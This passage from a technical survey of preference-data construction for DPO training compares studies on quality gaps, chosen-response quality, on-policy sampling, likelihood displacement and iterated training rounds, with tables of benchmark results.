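| Qwen3 14B, HelpSteer3 | 85.03 | 34.67 | 71.23 | 68.13 |
| Qwen3 14B, CAPS | 87.43 | 38.33 | 72.49 | 79.66 |

CAPS scored higher on every benchmark, most clearly in creative writing. But the synthetic pairs still depended on human judgment, because a model had extracted their criteria from the 35,000 HelpSteer3 pairs. In a fairer comparison, the researchers limited CAPS to criteria from 5,000 human pairs. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, a model trained on 3,000 of these CAPS pairs scored 30.33, the same as one trained on 5,000 HelpSteer3 pairs. With 6,500 CAPS pairs the score was 32.33, against 31.33 with 10,000 HelpSteer3 pairs. All results come from single training runs, so differences this small are uncertain.

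The two tests seem to improve results beyond what varied responses alone achieve. Random pairs from the same pool raised the 8-billion-parameter model's IFBench score from 25.67 to 29.67, and selecting pairs by only one kind of judge score raised it to at most 31.67. The full method reached 35.00. On PLawBench, a benchmark of Chinese legal practice, random pairs lowered the score from 41.29 to 33.39, while CAPS raised it to 47.89. The criteria for the legal pairs came from public statutes, so this gain did not depend on human preference labels.

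Scoring so many responses is expensive. The medical version of CAPS made about 5.4 million judge calls and kept only about 2,000 pairs. It cost an estimated $1,600 to $1,900 in total, or 80 to 95 cents per pair, while Tülu 3's ratings cost about four cents per pair.

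## Quality gap or absolute quality

Even when the responses in a pair differ mainly in quality, a developer has to decide whether to focus on improving the chosen response or widening the quality gap. Improving the chosen response usually requires a stronger model or a more careful judge. Widening the gap can be easier, since it can be done by using a worse rejected response.

Two papers from 2025 seem to give opposite advice. Pan and colleagues conclude that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and less on that of the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues propose the delta learning hypothesis, that a strong model can improve by learning from two weak responses as long as one is better than the other.

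### The argument for better chosen responses

Pan and colleagues start from their theorem that DPO multiplies each response's probability by a power of π_w/π_l. Replacing mediocre rejected responses with terrible ones mostly changes π_l for text that the chosen source almost never writes, where the ratio was already close to zero. The ratio stays about the same among good responses, so worse rejected responses add little once the chosen and rejected responses differ enough.

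A second theorem covers training in which the chosen responses stay fixed while the model being trained keeps generating new rejected responses. While the scaled margins are small, every pair has a gradient weight of about 1/2. The push against the rejected responses then cancels out on average, because the model's probabilities sum to one and it samples each response in proportion to its probability. This leaves the push towards the chosen responses and a small penalty for moving away from the reference model, so DPO in this setup is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

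To test these ideas, Pan and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the supervised checkpoint behind the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. They collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. In one set of runs, they kept the best response as chosen and varied the rejected one. In the other, they kept the worst response as rejected and varied the chosen one. The table gives the pairs' average reward-model scores and the trained models' results on three benchmarks. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are adjusted for length.

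| Chosen / rejected | Score of chosen | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | – | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 |
| Best / worst | −0.93 | 7.61 | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 |
| Best / low | −0.93 | 3.97 | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 |
| Best / medium | −0.93 | 3.25 | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 |
| Best / high | −0.93 | 2.29 | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 |
| High / worst | −3.22 | 5.32 | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 |
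| Medium / worst | −4.18 | 4.36 | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 |
| Low / worst | −4.90 | 3.64 | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response from high to worst raised it by only 2.9. The first change also widens the quality gap, so the gain could come from either the wider gap or the better chosen responses. Comparing best/low pairs (chosen/rejected) with low/worst pairs is more informative because their gaps are nearly equal. Models trained on the best/low pairs scored 8.7 points higher.

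The rejected responses still made a difference on UltraFeedback, where scores on all three benchmarks in the table fell steadily as the rejected response improved. Pan and colleagues report no consistent trend when only the rejected response changes, which fits the nearly flat results on a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, but not the UltraFeedback results.

They then built six datasets from UltraFeedback's original responses to separate the gap from the quality of the chosen response:

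| Score of chosen | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Widening the quality gap while keeping the chosen responses identical added 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap similar added 8.7 and 7.1 points. This is the strongest evidence for Pan and colleagues' claim, although changing the quality tier may also change which models wrote the responses, and so their style. A reward model set the tiers and an AI judge scores AlpacaEval 2, so some of the benefit could come from a style that both rate highly.

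The results also matched the second theorem's prediction. On UltraFeedback, DPO with newly sampled rejected responses scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses. On Open Assistant 2, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. Imitating good responses therefore accounts for most of the improvement on this benchmark.

Imitation did less for other skills. Supervised fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback responses left the model at 61.6 on MMLU and 74.1 on IFEval, both slightly below where it started. DPO on the same chosen responses, paired with the worst rejected ones, reached 64.8 and 77.4. The model apparently learned something from the contrast with bad responses that it did not learn from the good responses alone.

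Pan and colleagues also replaced a tenth of the pairs with ones that included the trained model's own response. They sampled eight responses and paired the best with the original chosen response, labeling the higher-scoring of the two as chosen and the other as rejected. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with high-quality chosen responses, but by only 1 to 2 points with low-quality ones.

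### Gains from two weak responses

The delta learning hypothesis is easy to test. If the chosen response in a pair is no better than what the model already writes, supervised fine-tuning on that response should hurt the model or at best leave it unchanged, while DPO on the pair should improve it.

Geng and colleagues first tested this with UltraFeedback-Weak, a version of UltraFeedback without responses from models rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes. The best remaining model was Vicuna 33B. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks:

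| Training | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Training the larger model to imitate the weak responses lowered its score by 7.8 points, while DPO on the same responses raised it by 0.6. GPT-4 had ranked the responses, however, so the supervision was not entirely weak.

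In the next experiment, which needed no judge, Llama 3.1 8B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered the same 50,000 prompts. Geng and colleagues then trained the larger model to prefer its own answers to the smaller model's. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, even though no chosen response was better than what it could already write. In separate runs, training with the labels reversed lowered the score to 63.2, and supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7.

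Geng and colleagues applied this idea at full scale with the simplified Tülu 3 recipe, which used Qwen 2.5 3B's responses as chosen and Qwen 2.5 1.5B's as rejected. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same checkpoint that Pan and colleagues used. The model's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for Tülu 3's own pairs. Both scores come from the best of several training runs, so the 0.4-point difference means little. The two sets of pairs performed about equally even though the simplified recipe's responses came from much weaker models, and GPT-4o rated its chosen responses at 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for Tülu 3's.

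The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 57.5, about the same as the starting model, but their strengths differed. These are seven of the eleven benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Starting model | Source of chosen responses | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.2 | 17.8 | 36.1 |
| MATH | 31.2 | 63.1 | 42.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 57.2 | 57.7 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| IFEval | 71.3 | 64.0 | 78.6 |
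| DROP | 61.2 | 31.5 | 62.0 |
| BBH | 69.2 | 57.6 | 69.4 |

The four largest gains came on benchmarks where the source of the chosen responses was stronger than the starting model, so some of the improvement may just be learning from better examples. IFEval is the clearest exception, since the trained model gained 7.3 points from a source that scored 7.3 points below it.

A still weaker pair of sources gives cleaner evidence. Qwen 2.5 1.5B averaged 45.8, 11.4 points below the starting model. Training with its responses as chosen and the 0.5B version's as rejected raised the starting model's average from 57.2 to 59.3. On GSM8K, the model improved from 76.0 to 79.8, even though the chosen source scored 66.2.

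### Why two weak sources can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted features of an input to pick one of two labels. The weights define a direction, and the closer it is to the correct direction, the more accurate the classifier is. In their setup, a student classifier trains to prefer one teacher's labels over those of a less accurate teacher.

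On average, each training step moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' directions. Because the first teacher is closer to the truth, this difference has a component towards the truth, even if both teachers are less accurate than the student. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors. Training helps at first if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 · s

where α_c, α_r and α_0 are the cosines of the angles between the correct direction and those of the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. The term s measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors.

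The condition holds for s below about 0.12 when the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time. Two random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so s is usually tiny. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would improve the student.

The result depends on the teachers' errors being random. Language models learn from overlapping text and often from each other's answers, so their errors are probably related. Two fixed models also differ in style consistently across prompts. Curci and colleagues therefore treat the hypothesis as valid only when spurious differences do not overwhelm the correctness signal. The small gains from fixed pairs in their experiments are consistent with this limit.

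### How far DPO extends a difference

Geng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which "better" simply meant having more bold headings. They asked Llama 3.2 3B to include bold sections in its responses, and it wrote 5.9 per response on average. They then generated 16,384 training examples with exact numbers of sections and trained separate copies of the model on different combinations:

| Training | Chosen | Rejected | Bold sections afterwards |
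|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning moved the number of sections the model wrote towards the number in the examples. DPO raised it far beyond anything in the data. After DPO training to prefer three sections over two, the model turned nearly every word into a heading.

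This was a great success by Geng and colleagues' measure, but the text was useless. The preference pairs only marked more sections as better, and none indicated that three were enough, so the model kept adding them. A developer who wants slightly more detailed answers could get extremely long ones in the same way.

The experiment is an extreme case because the number of sections differed by one in every pair, with no competing difference in quality, and Geng and colleagues chose the training settings using a validation set. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways at once, which spreads the training signal across those differences. But if one source shows a habit slightly more often than another, training could still make that habit much more common than it is in the chosen responses.

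The same thing can happen with safety, which matters more than layout. A model trained to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's responses over those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B became easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering harmful requests. Its average score for resisting such attempts fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suspect this happened because the 3B model, though better overall, is less safe than the 1.5B model. It scored 57.6 on these tests, while the 1.5B model scored 71.1. Training on Tülu 3's own pairs also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the prompts common to both sets of pairs may have contributed too.

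### How much contrast the pairs need

To measure the effect of the quality gap, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models, always using the larger model's responses as chosen. They used GPT-4o's ratings to estimate each model's quality on a five-point scale. The trained model's scores rose with the gap between the two source models up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

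Better chosen responses also helped only up to a point. Those from the 1.5-billion-parameter model helped less than the size of the quality gap would predict, probably because that model was much weaker than the one being trained. Once the model that wrote the chosen responses was about as good as the starting model, using a stronger one added little. DPO with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter model produced larger gains than supervised fine-tuning on responses from the 72-billion-parameter model.

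DPO on two datasets left the model worse than before. Both datasets took chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model and rejected responses from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. During training, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than what the model can write, because DPO then makes good responses less likely.

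Such a fall is possible because the loss depends on logarithms of probabilities. *Rethinking DPO* points out that this gives changes to the rejected response a disproportionate effect. For example, raising the chosen response's probability from 0.10 to 0.11 increases its logarithm by 0.10, while lowering the rejected response's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 decreases its logarithm by 0.69. The second change widens the margin about seven times as much, even though both probabilities change by 0.01.

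Label errors could also explain the two bad datasets. When GPT-4o relabelled the pairs from the 3- and 1.5-billion-parameter models, its labels matched the size-based ones 80.5% of the time. Agreement would probably be lower for two strong models of similar quality, because the smaller one would write the better answer more often. In these datasets, a narrower gap therefore means more wrong labels as well as less contrast. Pan and colleagues scored each response separately, which may explain why their narrow gaps did less harm.

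*Olmo 3* reports a similar problem in a full training recipe that used an AI judge. Pairs from a pool of mostly strong models gave poor results, probably because the chosen and rejected responses differed too little, even if the judge ranked them correctly. After the developers made sure that the rejected responses came from the weaker end of the range, the judged pairs clearly outperformed the preference data from OLMo 2, the previous version.

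The Olmo developers also combined these judged pairs with pairs labelled by model size alone. Each kind improved different benchmarks, and the mixture kept gains from both. A judge can recognise a good answer from a model that is usually weak, while pairing by size guarantees a large average difference in quality.

However, the wider contrast introduced a length bias. In much of the unfiltered data, the chosen response was longer than the rejected one. The developers controlled for length during DPO, which made the model's answers much shorter. Benchmark performance fell somewhat, but they accepted this because the answers were more usable and starting from concise answers could improve the reinforcement learning that followed.

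The stronger model's responses are not always longer. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777, perhaps because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. A model trained on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses gave answers about 200 characters longer than those of a model trained on size-based labels, apparently because GPT-4o introduced a length bias that the size-based labels lacked.

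### What a rejected response contributes

Cai and colleagues directly tested how much the rejected side matters by keeping the verified chosen programs fixed. They gradually replaced the 14-billion-parameter model's own failures with failures from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The share of programming problems solved rose from 59.73% when all the rejected programs came from the larger model to 63.28% when they all came from the smaller one.

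They also compared DPO with additional supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen programs. When the rejected responses were gibberish, DPO did hardly any better than fine-tuning for models of 14 billion parameters or more. This result fits Pan and colleagues' argument, since gibberish shares almost nothing with the responses a model might write. But real failed programs did better than gibberish at every size, so a rejected response can be informative even when the chosen one is already correct.

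Cai and colleagues explain the difference between useful and unhelpful failures with a task that asks for the largest number in a list. One failed program returns the smallest number. Another returns the largest number unless every number is negative, in which case it returns zero. The second program is nearly right, so it shares most of its features with the chosen program and gives DPO less to contrast.

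Their analysis summarises a source of rejected responses by its net effect on the first training step, relative to some other source:

net effect = a(1 − 2c)

Here a is the total amount that a source's responses move the step, forwards or backwards, along the direction that improves performance, and c is the share of that movement that goes backwards. A source with a = 1 and c = 0.4 has a net effect of 0.2. A source with a = 0.5 and c = 0.1 has a net effect of 0.4, so it is more useful even though its total movement is half as large. Neither a nor c is directly observable, so a developer cannot use the formula to choose a source in advance.

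The probability of the rejected responses under the reference model is a more practical guide. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this probability had a correlation of −0.97 with performance after training across sources. Cai and colleagues then changed the probability without changing the source. They sampled eight failed programs per prompt and selected either a likely or an unlikely one, keeping only prompts where the selected programs passed the same fraction of tests and had nearly the same length. With failures from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the unlikely programs gave a score of 63.14% and the likely ones 61.88%.

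The measured quality gap was the same in both cases, so this difference came from the kind of failure, not the size of the gap. All of these results come from programming and mathematics, where a test can confirm that the chosen response is right. In advice or creative writing, a response that has low probability under the reference model may just have an unfamiliar style.

### Whether the two claims conflict

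Under Pan and colleagues' theorem, a model can become much better than its chosen responses, although they write that this should not be expected. In the earlier example, the chosen source is correct 70% of the time and the rejected source 60%, so DPO at β = 1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.56. If the starting model is correct 75% of the time, its odds rise from 3 to 1 to 4.67 to 1, which is 82% accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses would pull the same model down towards 70%.

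The theorem also implies that, in this example, doubling the chosen source's odds of being correct has the same effect as halving the rejected source's. The advantage of better chosen responses in Pan and colleagues' experiments must therefore come from something that a single right-or-wrong trait leaves out. One possibility is coverage, since the chosen responses contain whole answers that the model can learn to write, while the rejected ones only show what to avoid.

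The theorem cannot explain the bold-heading result, since no response in the data has 81 sections. A real network can learn "more sections" as a general direction because its weights are shared. This kind of generalisation can make a model better than both of the weak examples it learned from, but it can also exaggerate a bad habit.

More of the conflict disappears if chosen responses only need to meet a minimum standard. Geng and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen source matters when it is well below the starting model's, and matters much less above that level. If many of Pan and colleagues' lower-quality responses fell below that level, the two groups would be measuring different parts of the same curve. Pan and colleagues do not report how the starting model's own responses score on their scale, so their results cannot show whether this happened.

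Some disagreement remains. The best responses in Pan and colleagues' data were clearly better than the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2, since training the model to imitate them nearly tripled its score. Yet moving the chosen response from high to best quality added 5.6 points when the worst response was the rejected one, while Geng and colleagues' gains had levelled off. The starting checkpoint cannot explain the difference because both groups used the same one.

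The choice of benchmarks might explain the different results. Most of Pan and colleagues' evidence comes from AlpacaEval 2, which rewards a style of answer that a model can pick up by imitation. Geng and colleagues averaged it with ten other benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, reasoning or code. The training also differed. Pan and colleagues trained for two passes through the data with β = 0.1. Geng and colleagues trained for one pass with β at 5 or 10, using a version of the loss that divides each log-probability by the response's length.

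The results are compatible enough to suggest an order of priorities for developers. The chosen responses should be at least about as good as the model's own, and the rejected ones should be clearly worse in the quality that training is meant to improve. Beyond that, improving the chosen responses seems most worthwhile when the aim is to change how the model writes. When the aim is correctness, the content of the rejected responses deserves more attention.

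### An experiment that could separate them

The most direct test would use DPO to train two starting models on the same pairs, one weaker than the source of the chosen responses and one stronger. The rejected responses would be clearly worse than both the chosen responses and the models' own. If the absolute quality of the chosen responses sets the limit, DPO should improve the weaker model and leave the stronger one unchanged or worse. If the quality gap within each pair is enough, both models should improve, even though supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses hurts the stronger one.

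The experiment would need to vary the quality gap and the quality of the chosen responses independently, with chosen responses below, equal to and above each model's own level. The same mixture of models should write the chosen and rejected responses in every dataset, so that a change in quality does not also change the style. An independent scorer should check each label, since labeling errors are otherwise more common when the gap is narrow. The evaluation should include human comparisons as well as benchmarks, because a model that fills its answers with headings may still do well on an automatic measure.

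## Pairs drawn from the trained model's own responses

A response is on-policy if it comes from the model being trained or a recent copy of it, and off-policy otherwise. On-policy pairs target mistakes the model actually makes, as in the radiator example.

Pairs drawn from a model's own samples can only train it to choose among answers it already produces. Suppose one answer to a prompt is much better than the rest, but the model writes it only once in a thousand attempts. Five samples have a 0.5% chance of including it, and 400 samples have a 33% chance. If the answer never appears, no pair can mark it as chosen. Another model or a person could supply it, but that could add the style differences described in earlier sections.

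### When a training step makes a response more likely

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, work out which responses gain from a step of DPO. For each response, they compare its actual win rate in the data with the win rate that the model's current implicit rewards predict. If the actual rate is higher, the step makes the response more probable. If it is lower, the response becomes less probable. For a small step,

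change in implicit reward ≈ 2α × (actual win rate − predicted win rate) × frequency × sensitivity²

Here α is the learning rate, frequency is how often the response appears in the pairs, and sensitivity is how strongly its implicit reward depends on the model's weights.

At the start of training, every predicted win rate is 50%, so a response gains if it wins more than half of its comparisons. In on-policy pairs, it is compared with the model's other answers, so it only has to be better than what the model usually writes. A response that wins 80% of the time keeps gaining until its predicted win rate reaches 80%. If it appears in 1% of the pairs instead of 10%, each step moves it a tenth as far, so a good response that the model rarely writes gains slowly.

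The formula leaves out the effect of shared weights. When Kim, Bai and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more probable. Shared weights can also distort what DPO learns. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs an example with three responses, unlimited data and labels that follow Bradley–Terry exactly. DPO can still learn the right preference, the opposite one or nothing, depending on how often each pair of responses is compared. How a developer samples responses can therefore change the result even if every label is sound.

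Kim, Bai and colleagues also study a simplified model whose "response" is a single number drawn from a bell curve. The reward rises as the number gets closer to a target. When the model is far from the target, pairing the best of K draws with a random draw helps optimisation by giving the loss more curvature than pairing two random draws would. Near the target, it gives the loss less curvature. The case for best-of-K sampling is therefore strongest early in training.

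In an experiment that started from the supervised Tülu 3 8B checkpoint, replacing UltraFeedback's chosen responses with the model's own highest-scoring samples produced modest gains. After one round, the new model won 52.7% of comparisons against one trained on the original pairs. The second-round model won 52.1% against the first-round model and 58.6% against the model trained on the original pairs.

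### On-policy and off-policy pairs compared

The benefit of on-policy pairs depends on the model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds, using either UltraFeedback's responses or the model's own in each round. The same reward model labelled every pair, so the source of the responses was the main difference. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

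| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | – | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | – | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.4 | about 22 | 5.7 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

Llama did best with its own responses in both rounds. Zephyr gained more than twice as much from UltraFeedback's responses as from its own in the first round, but gained most from its own in the second. Phi-2 got slightly worse with on-policy pairs in the first round, although its scores are so low that a difference of one or two points means little.

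Sun and colleagues attribute the pattern to two stages of training, in which a model first needs varied responses to learn what the labels reward and later needs high-quality responses close to its own. This explanation is plausible because Llama 3 8B Instruct had already been through preference training, while this version of Zephyr had only had supervised fine-tuning. It also fits the simpler point about coverage, since a weak model's samples may include few good answers. Pan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on on-policy data can make training unstable.

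### Choosing two responses from many samples

If a good answer is rare, drawing more samples should help. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Finding the Sweet Spot* by pairing the highest-scoring sample with the lowest-scoring one.

They used two models with only supervised fine-tuning, based on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and the Instruct versions of both families. The models answered UltraFeedback prompts, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored the answers. Llama 3 8B Instruct started with a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 23.75%. After DPO on highest-over-lowest pairs, it scored as follows:

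| Samples per prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 31.86% |
| 5 | 45.23% |
| 20 | 46.88% |
| 60 | 42.98% |
| 400 | 42.01% |

The first few samples raise the score substantially, but it falls somewhere after 20. The other models did not improve consistently with more samples either.

To find better pairs, Xiao and colleagues computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each prompt's scores. They picked the responses nearest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ, plus the lowest- and highest-scoring ones. Using 200 samples per prompt, they built one dataset for each of the 21 possible pairs of these seven positions and trained all four models on each dataset. Pairs that preferred the μ + 2σ response to the μ − 2σ response worked best in most cases, and gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a win rate of 48.18%.

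A smaller test with 400 samples shows the pattern for the same model:

| Rejected response | Highest score as chosen | μ + 2σ as chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.01% | 39.35% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.09% | 50.71% |
| μ − σ | 48.27% | 48.41% |
| μ | 48.21% | 46.79% |
| μ + σ | 42.32% | 35.15% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.42% | – |

Rejected responses anywhere from two standard deviations below the mean (μ − 2σ) to the mean itself worked fairly well. Results were clearly worse when the rejected response was the very worst one or was too close to the chosen response. Avoiding both extremes therefore seems more important than choosing a response at exactly μ − 2σ.

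Suppose a model writes 200 answers to the radiator prompt, with a mean score of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The target scores are two standard deviations from the mean, 7.6 for the chosen response and 4.4 for the rejected one. The answer nearest to 7.6 includes every step, and the answer nearest to 4.4 doesn't say when to close the valve. The lowest-scoring answer, at 2.1, repeats its first sentence until it hits the length limit. Using that answer as the rejected response would teach the model to avoid a rare breakdown, while using the one nearest to 4.4 would correct a mistake it might often make.

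Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 200 is about 2.7 above it. The lowest score is on average equally far below the mean, so with many samples the two responses become very easy to tell apart. Of the six datasets they tracked, the one with highest-over-lowest pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. Extreme scores are also more likely to reflect the reward model's mistakes, which would produce the same decline.

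They propose a rule that needs less computation, taking the best of all the samples as chosen and the worst of five random samples as rejected. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, although on average it falls closer to μ − σ. The rule still improved three of the models steadily up to 200 samples, while Llama 3 8B Instruct declined slightly between 100 and 200. This supports the view that the rejected response only needs to be moderately bad. However, going from five samples to 400 raised the Llama model's score by only about four points, even with rejected responses near μ − 2σ.

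### When the chosen response becomes less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response, as it did in two of Geng and colleagues' datasets. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this "likelihood displacement" and linked it to pairs of similar responses. Several groups had already noticed the chosen response's probability falling, but Razin and colleagues gave the first detailed account of where the lost probability goes.

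They began with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and responses of a single token. They trained each model on one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "No" and "Yes" |
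| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "No", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "Sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to another wording of the same answer, but harmful if it moves to the opposite answer, as when training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" makes it say "Yes".

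Razin and colleagues trace this to the way a network represents tokens as vectors. An update moves the model's internal state along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. To see the effect, give "No" the vector (2, 1), "Never" (3, 1) and "Yes" (−2, 1), where the first number measures negativity. "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 0), which points away from negativity. A token's score changes in proportion to the dot product of its vector with this direction, which is −2 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". "No" gains on "Never", as the label requires, but "Yes" gains more than either. (The example leaves out changes to the vectors themselves.)

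For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_w and H_l are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the chosen and rejected responses,

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

A higher CHES score should mean more displacement. In models trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, the ranking of the groups by score exactly matched their ranking by how far the probability of the chosen responses fell. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen responses became more probable. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement, so two responses can look quite different and still have similar representations inside the model.

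The harm was clearest when models were trained to refuse unsafe requests using pairs of their own responses. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge marked refusals as better than answers. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so a reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B, apparently because making the rejected refusals less likely also made refusals in general less likely.

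Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented the fall in refusal rates but raised them less. *More is Less* found a safety advantage for self-generated pairs, but these results show that such pairs can also make a model less safe if the two responses don't differ in the behaviour that matters.

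Later work confirms that displacement is common. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on both training and test data. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found it in a small model trained on Anthropic-HH, which has human labels, so synthetic labels are not the cause. The explanation is less settled. Kim, Bai and colleagues found that a training step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response, while a step on a whole batch lowered the probability of many chosen responses because updates for related responses interfered with each other. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups attribute displacement to pairs of similar responses but measure similarity differently.

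Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has worked well and many answers are acceptable. It can be more damaging in mathematics, where few responses are correct and the lost probability is likely to go to a wrong answer. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) addresses the problem by changing the loss instead of the pairs.

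Very unlikely rejected responses can also distort training, through what *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the squeezing effect. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%, and the last is the rejected one. Lowering its probability raises the scores of the other two in proportion to their probabilities, so one large step moves the first to about 95% and the second to about 5%, even though the second was not rejected. If the rejected token had started at 50%, with the others at 45% and 5%, a step of the same size would leave the 5% token almost unchanged.

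On-policy rejected responses reduce squeezing because the model already gives them a reasonable probability. This seems to conflict with Cai and colleagues' finding that unlikely rejected programs produced better models than likely ones. But their chosen programs had all passed tests, and their benchmark counted correct solutions, so a model's responses could become much less varied without the model scoring lower.

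### Repeated rounds of generating, labelling and training

On-policy pairs become off-policy as the model changes, so developers often sample new responses, label them and train again, usually with the latest model as the new reference model. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that updating the reference model this way carries errors forward, because each round measures the model's change from a reference that already contains the previous round's mistakes.

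The formula for two responses shows how a small bias can grow. Suppose a judge prefers bulleted answers 55% of the time when the content is equal. At β = 0.5, one round of ideal training multiplies the odds of a bulleted answer by (0.55/0.45)² = 1.49. If each round starts from the previous round's model, three rounds multiply the odds by 3.3 and six rounds by 11. If each round restarts from the original model and reference, the factor stays at 1.49.

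*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment that gave a model a trait and then ran repeated rounds of DPO. Two of the traits studied grew from round to round when each round continued from the previous model, and in some runs they became extreme. The traits mostly did not grow when each round restarted from the initial model. The title's claim that repeated fine-tuning mostly changes little therefore does not apply to every form of iterative DPO.

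Theory gives a more optimistic picture under ideal conditions. In their simplified model with a single number as the response, Kim, Bai and colleagues prove that repeated DPO converges on the target. After t rounds, the remaining share of the original error is

β / (β + 2tσ₀²)

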